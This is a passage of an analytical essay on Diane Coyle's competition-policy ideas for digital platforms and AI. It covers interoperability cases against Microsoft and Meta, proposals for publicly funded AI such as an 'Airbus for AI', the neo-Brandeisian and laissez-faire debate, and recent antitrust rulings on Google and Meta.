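Another part of the European ruling fits Coyle's argument better. The court upheld an order that Microsoft give makers of competing server software the technical information they needed to work with Windows. The developers of Samba, an open-source program, obtained it later that year. In a later case, Microsoft promised the European Commission in September 2025 that it would sell its office software at a lower price without Teams, its chat and video service, and make it easier for competing services to connect.

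The CMA may follow that example. In *Getting down to business*, Macfarlanes notes that the authority referred to the Teams commitments when it opened its Microsoft case and stressed easy integration between competing AI applications and "existing IT workflows". Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026) lists bundling and integration among the areas for possible action. The case closely resembles the situation Coyle described in 2023, and its result should show whether the Act can deliver what she asked for.

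A firm can also withdraw access it once gave, as Meta did with WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, while keeping its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app. The European Commission opened an investigation in December, and in March 2026 Meta offered competitors access in Europe for a fee. Coyle's cash machine comparison allows for fees. But a dominant firm that sets its own fee can make access too expensive to be useful, so an interoperability rule probably needs to limit the price.

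### The public option

A public option is a publicly funded service that competes with private ones under a different business model. Coyle (2022), in *The Public Option*, argued that tougher regulation might reduce the harms of digital platforms but would leave in place the advertising model that causes them. Firms that sell advertising need people's attention, so their algorithms promote whatever attracts the most clicks. She therefore proposed a public service competitor.

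Her model is the BBC, which British households pay for through a licence fee. She made the comparison in a July 2018 *Financial Times* article, which the Bennett School of Public Policy (2018) quotes, and explained it more fully in *Does the BBC offer a model for public service digital platforms?* (2022). Because the BBC does not sell advertising in Britain, it can compete on quality, innovation and range as well as popularity, and other broadcasters have to respond. She sees nothing wrong with advertising as long as a large competitor has another source of income. Coyle was a trustee of the BBC from 2007 to 2014 and acknowledges that she is predisposed to value it.

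She developed this argument for social media, and it only partly fits AI. Most chatbot companies in 2023 relied on subscriptions and business customers, so they had less reason to compete for users' attention. The argument became more relevant in early 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

A government that pays for an AI assistant might influence what it tells people. Coyle's answer is a publicly funded, legally independent body like the BBC. But she wrote the 2022 post just after a minister had threatened to abolish the licence fee, which suggests how a government can use funding to put pressure on such a body. A better answer is that people could switch to commercial assistants if they stopped trusting the public one.

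A public assistant might not attract many users at first. British children aged 4 to 15 spend more time on YouTube than with all public service broadcasters combined, according to IPPR's *Levelling the playing field*. Jay (2023), in *A 'Public Service Internet'*, found that the public service mission had never fully moved beyond broadcasting. If hardly anyone uses a public service, commercial firms have no need to respond to it. Chatham House, which has published a proposal for "a kind of BBC for AI", argues that AI is unlikely to bring widespread growth until the public trusts it. A public assistant could attract people who distrust the commercial ones, though they may not want an assistant at all.

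### From CERN to Airbus

In February 2023 Coyle suggested that democratic governments could create "a CERN for generative AI", a reference to the European physics laboratory that its member states fund together, or set up a publicly funded competitor to commercial LLMs. She described the CERN-like body as a way to develop protections against fakery, trolling and other online harms, so it would have been closer to a safety institute than to a rival of OpenAI. She did not estimate what either would cost.

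By 2025 Coyle had settled on building a competitor. In her Social Europe column *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure*, she called for an "Airbus for AI" that would be publicly funded and commercially managed. Her reasons were now as much about security as about competition. She doubted that European governments could depend on American technology firms, citing concerns about Elon Musk's satellite service, Starlink, and she thought Chinese suppliers were no better.

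*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief that Coyle co-wrote, proposes that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK each contribute a company or public laboratory. These would jointly carry out the most expensive stage of training and sell access through a single interface, and each country would then adapt the models to its own language and needs. The brief rates research consortia, including proposals for a CERN for AI, as uncompetitive because they have the "wrong incentives for product" and little access to capital. A CERN might still suit the safety research that Coyle described in 2023, but she and her co-authors evidently no longer see it as a way to compete.

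In the brief, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a new public model for $30 million or a data centre for $500 million will not challenge the leading laboratories, and that a leading model might cost $2 billion to train. The proposed company would therefore start with existing open models. They think ten people could produce a first product in three months, using about $150,000 of computing power. That would be a cheap way to test demand, but the computing budget is less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of training a leading model. A project that small cannot support their claim that a consortium would "immediately become a global contender".

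The EU also plans to spend heavily on large AI computing centres called "gigafactories". Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* raises the concern that this spending might only advance a kind of AI shaped by a few dominant companies, while committing land, water and electricity for years. The AI Now Institute (2024) earlier asked whether the evidence for AI's long-term benefits was strong enough to justify public investment. Tan and colleagues reply that governments are buying the computers anyway, and will get more from them by working together.

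Airbus is a poor precedent for speed. European governments founded it in 1970, and it first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, whereas a leading AI model now typically keeps its position for a few months. A public laboratory might be able to stay a year or so behind, since the cost of matching older models falls so quickly. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions showed that they could build a large model themselves by training Apertus on a public supercomputer, and they published its data and methods as well as the model. But according to the brief, which appeared a month earlier, national laboratories such as Switzerland's had gained only "a bit of traction", in the public sector, and publicly funded models in general were going unused.

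Private European firms have had trouble finding users too. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country, in 2025. Coyle would create demand by having governments commit to buying the new company's services. These commitments could give the company steady income, as advance orders did for Airbus. They could also keep a poor product on the market and shut out better private ones, a danger acknowledged in the brief. Tan and colleagues want clear milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails.

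Disagreements between governments could slow it further. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* suggests that the difficulty of coordinating EU members might outweigh the benefit of combining their efforts in a dispute with the United States over access to models, partly because eastern members depend on American troops. The brief proposes starting with two laboratories, limiting early membership to about four, and refusing permanent national quotas. It cites Gaia-X, a European cloud project damaged by infighting, as one example of failure.

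Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* recommends instead that Europe adopt AI quickly and keep the market for models competitive, by compulsion if necessary. It agrees with Coyle about interoperability but not about the need to build a public alternative. The choice depends largely on how far Europe can rely on foreign suppliers. If it can, competition among them, including from cheap open models, may keep prices low without a public laboratory. If it can't, a public laboratory could be worth having even with a small market share, if its models could keep hospitals, companies and government offices running when foreign ones became unavailable.

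## Where does she stand between the neo-Brandeisians and laissez-faire economists?

Coyle shares much of the neo-Brandeisians' alarm about the largest technology firms, but her remedies are closer to those of mainstream competition economists. In 2018 she wanted authorities to use existing law more boldly without changing its purpose. Her language about corporate power has become much stronger since then, but there is little sign that she has adopted the neo-Brandeisian programme.

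Much of the dispute concerns the consumer welfare standard, the rule that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on consumers. The standard owes much to Robert Bork's 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* and to other members of the Chicago School, who were sceptical of intervention in markets. It covers quality and innovation as well as price in principle, but officials concentrate on price, which is easier to measure. Coyle noticed that the UK's merger guidelines listed better quality and new products among the benefits of competition, but then discussed almost only prices.

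### The neo-Brandeisian case

The neo-Brandeisians take their name from Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer and Supreme Court justice who opposed the industrial monopolies of the early twentieth century. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia who later advised President Biden on competition, set out to revive Brandeis's economic ideas. Wu stresses that Brandeis cared about how economic conditions affect people's character and the nation, so cheap goods alone would not have ended his objection to monopolies.

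Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, made the detailed argument about platforms in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). She argued that an authority that waits for prices to rise will act too late, because the firm will already be dominant. Once a platform has attracted enough users, its position largely sustains itself. Amazon can also study the merchants who sell through its site and use what it learns to compete against them.

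Khan considered two solutions. One was to restore older antitrust principles, including limits on vertical integration, which would restrict platforms from owning businesses that compete with their customers. The other was to accept that some platforms will dominate and regulate them like utilities or common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms. The Washington think tank ITIF (2023) called her reform proposals "unnecessary and harmful".

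Wu's newer book, *The Age of Extraction* (2025), argues that platforms first help other businesses and later take an increasing share of what those businesses earn. According to Washington Monthly (2025), Amazon's fees rose from about 19% of a seller's revenue in 2014 to more than 50% in 2023. Coyle gave no such figures when she said platforms were underpaying sellers. The fee increase overstates the rise in Amazon's power, however, because the later total includes delivery and advertising, and some sellers may be buying more services.

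Wu told Cox (2025), in *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, that extraction means taking more than people would pay in a competitive market. That is very close to an economist's definition of market power. But Wu goes much further than most economists on the consequences, arguing that monopoly leads to inequality, then resentment, and then authoritarian government. Washington Monthly's reviewer, who wanted a stronger book for the anti-monopoly cause, complained that Wu offers little evidence for the early steps and relies too heavily on Amazon.

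### The case for restraint

"Laissez-faire" is a loose label for the economists on the other side, who mostly want authorities to intervene less often. The economist David Evans stresses competition for the market, meaning rivalry to replace the dominant firm. His example is Facebook, which nearly failed to adapt when its users moved from desktop computers to phones in 2012, and which hired hundreds of engineers to catch up. Evans thinks fear of such moments keeps dominant firms working hard for their users. Coyle tells the same story but emphasizes that Facebook responded partly by buying a series of small mobile companies.

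Nicolas Petit, a legal scholar, argues that the technology giants compete intensely with one another outside their core businesses, and treats their high research spending as evidence that they feel threatened. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, made a similar point in a 2018 lecture quoted in Hear This Idea's *Diane Coyle on Tech Giants and Digital Monopolies*. Coyle checked this claim against Evans's comparison of the five largest firms. In most of the areas it covers, such as search, maps and social networking, she found only one or two strong competitors, usually from among those five.

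Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright argued in 2010 that economists knew too little about how competition affects innovation to say which antitrust policies would help consumers. They emphasised that a wrong decision might stop a useful product or discourage others from trying something similar. An older Chicago argument is that competitors eventually erode a monopoly, while a bad legal precedent can last for decades.

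A calculation shows where Khan disagrees. Let *p* be the probability that some conduct is harmful, *N* the loss from wrongly allowing it and *F* the loss from wrongly forbidding it. An authority that wants to minimise expected losses should intervene when *pN* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *N*). That threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal, 20% if the loss from wrongly allowing the conduct is four times as large, and 80% if the loss from wrongly forbidding it is four times as large.

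Khan thinks *N* is very large for platforms because their dominance is hard to reverse. Evans's argument implies that it is small, since a newcomer will soon correct the mistake. They could agree on the probability that a takeover will cause harm and still reach opposite decisions about it.

### Coyle's answer in 2018

Coyle's immediate concern was that authorities had no common method. In 2012 a Paris court ordered Google to pay €500,000 to Evermap, a mapping company that had accused it of predatory pricing for letting other websites use its maps free. An appeal court reversed the decision three years later. In England, a judge decided that StreetMap, another competitor, had lost users because it invested too little in its product. He added that the law should not hinder innovation even if Google's conduct had some anti-competitive effects.

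Coyle proposed that any assessment of a digital market should ask three sets of questions:

1. What incentives do firms have to invest and innovate, and have established firms made it hard for newcomers to reach a viable size?
2. What do consumers lose over time, and how large is that loss compared with the benefits they receive now?
3. When a large platform enters a neighbouring market or buys a company there, what happens to competition and innovation in that market and among the platform's suppliers?

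These questions keep consumer welfare as the goal but give more weight to future products than to current prices. Coyle also wants authorities to abandon conventional market definition and examine a platform's whole "ecosystem", including its suppliers and the markets it subsidises. A takeover in robotics could then matter in a case about an online retailer.

Like Petit, Coyle would look closely at research spending, but she would also ask what it pays for. Research that improves a service is a better sign of competition than research that helps a firm target advertisements. She also wanted authorities to look for "predatory innovation", which includes design changes that make competitors' products incompatible with a dominant platform.

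She was toughest on acquisitions. She wrote that a takeover of a small innovator was more likely than not to weaken competition, and wanted authorities to be highly sceptical of any further purchases by large platforms, even in apparently unrelated fields. She quoted the economist Carl Shapiro, who accepted that authorities would sometimes block the purchase of a company that would never have become a serious competitor. In terms of the calculation above, both think *N* is much larger than *F* when a dominant firm buys a possible challenger. When the Furman panel also recommended stricter merger control, ITIF (2019) objected that buying a company can be a good way to develop a new technology.

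The weakness of Coyle's method is that it has no clear threshold for action. Two careful investigators could agree on the answers to all three sets of questions and still disagree about whether to intervene, especially since economists, as she acknowledged, had no settled way to weigh present benefits against future losses. The investigators would also have to judge whether a company's research was useful, which the company would know far more about.

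Coyle used this last argument herself against pre-approval of algorithms, an idea she attributed to Khan among others. There is also no obvious standard for approval, because a platform that matches varied products to people with varied tastes may have no single "correct" price for an official to judge its algorithm against.

### Break-ups

The 2018 paper promised progress "without radical measures", and the panel took the same approach a year later. Its report appeared days after the American senator Elizabeth Warren called for large technology firms to be broken up and regulated like utilities. City AM's *We don't need to break up big tech* presented the report as a rejection of her plan.

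Philip Marsden, another member of the panel, gave the panel's reasons in MLex's *Cutting up tech giants won't 'release competitive forces,' Furman report co-author says*. It had not found enough evidence to justify a break-up, doubted that one would help competition, and knew that the UK's competition authority already had the power to order one. Regulating platforms as utilities would assume that they were natural monopolies, and the panel wanted to keep the market open to new firms. LSE Blogs gives email as an example of how common standards can provide the benefits of a large network without a single owner.

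Marsden also called the American argument about the consumer welfare standard "more of a distraction" in Truth on the Market's *Breaking Up* (2019). Coyle put her name to the panel's report, so she presumably accepted its position on break-ups in 2019. But Marsden spoke only for himself in dismissing the wider debate, which Coyle had taken seriously enough to set out Khan's case at some length.

### The time test

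Coyle accepted that newcomers had displaced dominant technology firms before. Facebook overtook MySpace, and Apple took much of the phone market from BlackBerry and Nokia. But she argued that the laissez-faire defence would weaken the longer today's leaders stayed in place, and would be much stronger if a challenger displaced one of them. When she wrote, Google had led search for about 15 years and Facebook had led social media for ten. In 2019 the Digital Competition Expert Panel concluded that this turnover appeared to have stopped. By late 2026 Google's lead had lasted about 24 years and Facebook's 18.

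Google's 24 years as the dominant search engine are strong evidence against frequent disruption but weak evidence against occasional disruption. If a dominant search engine had a 10% chance of being displaced each year, it would have only an 8% chance of lasting 24 years (0.9²⁴). If the annual chance were 3%, it would have a 48% chance of lasting that long (0.97²⁴). Coyle also chose Google and Facebook as examples after they had survived, which weakens the evidence.

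A firm may also last because it keeps improving, which is why Coyle called longevity suggestive rather than definitive. Her test can strengthen one side of an argument, but an authority could not use it to decide when to act because she did not say how many years would be enough.

### Is generative AI the disruption?

Generative AI is the best candidate so far for the kind of shock Evans had in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when Google became dominant in search, and both now compete with it at the forefront of AI. Truth on the Market's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* calls the sector a "street fight" and points out that the most visible consumer AI company is OpenAI. The OECD partly agrees. It considers the market "highly oligopolistic" but finds that the leaders face strong pressure from new models.

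But newcomers can succeed in a new market without displacing anyone in the old one. An American court had to consider this distinction in the government's case against Google, filed in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, where the government estimated that it handled about 90% of American queries. The government then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

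In September 2025 Mehta refused. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and he was reluctant to impose drastic remedies while new competitors were attracting so much money and so many users. He ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and banned exclusive distribution contracts, but Google may still pay Apple and others to feature its search engine. Policy Circle's *US Big Tech's AI race is becoming a race for monopoly* notes that the restrictions also cover Gemini.

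The ruling partly supports each side. Mehta treated AI as a real threat to Google, as Evans would have expected. But he also thought Google might use its distribution deals to dominate AI, the danger Coyle calls envelopment. His choice of data sharing over a break-up closely resembles the Furman panel's approach, though Coyle's opinion of the ruling can only be inferred.

Later evidence suggests that Google is adapting well. Its search revenue grew about 15% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would use Gemini models in a new version of its Siri assistant. Evans could reply that a credible threat is enough for his argument, and Google did rebuild its search page around AI once it faced one. Coyle's test is stricter because it requires actual displacement, which has not happened in search.

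Social media is a harder case for her. In November 2025 another American judge, James Boasberg, rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. He found that the agency had not proved Meta still had a monopoly, largely because people now spend so much time on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok has taken much of Facebook's audience, though with short videos rather than a better network of friends. The decision did not settle whether Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 had harmed competition in the years before TikTok arrived, which is the kind of harm Coyle wanted authorities to prevent.

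Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that after a financial crash the dominant firms could absorb their struggling competitors, much as happened with American railways. Authorities would then have to decide whether to let a large platform rescue a failing laboratory by buying it. Coyle's scepticism about acquisitions would count against such a deal, but blocking it would not save the laboratory.

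### Has she moved since 2018?

Coyle knows from experience how hard merger decisions are. In a 2023 interview, *We don't really know where to attribute welfare in digital markets*, she recalled a 2007 merger between two British video game retailers, which together would dominate the sale of second-hand games. Her four-member Competition Commission group split evenly, and she cleared the merger with her casting vote as chair. The merged company's profits soared for two years, and then it went bankrupt. "So I don't know who was right," she said.

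In the same interview she complained that competition law had been slow to adapt to digital markets. She called the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, "a big step", and thought the British government was doing too little. She said confronting the platforms would take courage because of their political power. In her 2018 paper she had mentioned politics mainly in a footnote, where she agreed with Shapiro that antitrust was poorly suited to dealing with problems such as corporate money in elections.

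Her tone was harsher by February 2024, when she described the "overwhelming power" of big technology firms and the "monopoly rents" they collect in a column for Social Europe. She supported measures to increase competition but wrote that they were "not enough". She also wanted publicly owned digital infrastructure, including systems for identification, payments and data exchange. In March 2025 she told Project Syndicate that the platforms "wield a lot of power, full stop".

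Coyle nevertheless argued that critics of the largest platforms lose credibility if they ignore what users gain. She wrote this soon after the US government sued Apple in March 2024, in *Markets and Power in Digital Capitalism*, her FT Chinese review of the sociologist Philipp Staab's book. She compared the largest platforms to company towns, which combined real amenities with control over residents' lives.

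The review also discussed Amazon's attempt to buy the robot vacuum maker iRobot. Amazon abandoned the deal because it expected American and European regulators to block it. Using older methods, regulators would have treated vacuum cleaners and online retail as separate markets, Coyle wrote, but under the newer approach they recognise that such purchases have helped digital companies build their power. She had made this ecosystem argument herself in 2018, so she probably approved of the newer approach. But she also saw a drawback, since founders might no longer be able to count on selling their companies to a technology giant. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. Nobody can know whether it would have done better under Amazon, but its failure shows that blocking a deal can have a real downside.

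Coyle reviewed Tim Wu's *The Age of Extraction* for the *Financial Times* in November 2025 and called it "a must-read", as quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book. In the opening paragraphs, which appear in The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2025), she based the recommendation on Wu's "record of insight, indeed prescience". She observed that his analysis of dominance had not changed since his earlier books but that his tone had become urgent and pessimistic. She thought highly of Wu's judgement about where technology markets were heading, but this does not commit her to his remedies, which include price caps, common carrier rules and limits on the lines of business a platform may enter.

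Later that month Coyle wrote on her blog of a "disgruntled world of concentrated power and authoritarianism". Wu also connects the two, but Coyle did so only in passing, in a review of a different book. She has probably moved towards the neo-Brandeisians in how serious she thinks the problem is, but much less in what she would do about it. Some of the change in tone may also come from the difference between a law journal and a newspaper column.

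### The camps on AI

The neo-Brandeisians want to act before AI markets settle. In its 2023 report *AI in the Public Interest*, the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, proposed treating cloud computing as essential infrastructure and separating it from the largest firms' other businesses. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own Gemini. A separate cloud company would have less reason to favour Gemini, but Google might lose some of the benefits of designing its chips, data centres and models together.

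Wu's limits on lines of business have a similar purpose, since they could stop platforms from using existing monopolies to dominate AI. FT Chinese's *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI* warns that without strong enforcement, generative AI could make the largest firms' advantage irreversible. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that "Big Tech" is trying to become "Big AI" through the exclusionary practices it has used before.

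Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, is less worried about the usual sources of digital power. In a 2019 article she argued that network effects can be unstable, that digital technology often makes switching easier, and that data seldom give one firm an advantage others cannot get elsewhere. Her reasoning predates ChatGPT but applies to businesses that can easily switch models, though less well to those that have tied an assistant closely into their systems.

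Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland studied foundation models in 2023 and found strong competition among them. But they warned that a handful of companies could still freeze the market, so they saw an important role for the law in keeping it open. Coyle's position is fairly close to theirs, although in August 2023 she was much more doubtful that competition would last.

Other writers see less need for new rules. ICLE, an American research centre generally sceptical of intervention, argues that existing competition law can deal with exclusionary conduct, and that officials could misread a fast-changing market if they apply ideas developed for older platforms. Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further and suggest that some market power in AI "might be a good thing", because the industry is highly innovative despite having few companies. Coyle's 2018 method allows for that argument because it judges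 markets largely by their innovation. She would also ask who was missing from the market, and whether the leading firms' suppliers and customers could still afford to innovate.

On remedies, Coyle has so far preferred opening dominant services to competitors and creating public alternatives. Her 2023 proposal that Microsoft should sell its office software without its AI assistant would separate two products but leave the company whole. Whether she would support separating cloud services from AI models can only be inferred. Her concern about whole ecosystems is a reason for her to support it, particularly as cloud providers now own stakes in the laboratories they supply. Her record on break-ups suggests that she would try access rules first and want evidence that they had failed before supporting a separation.
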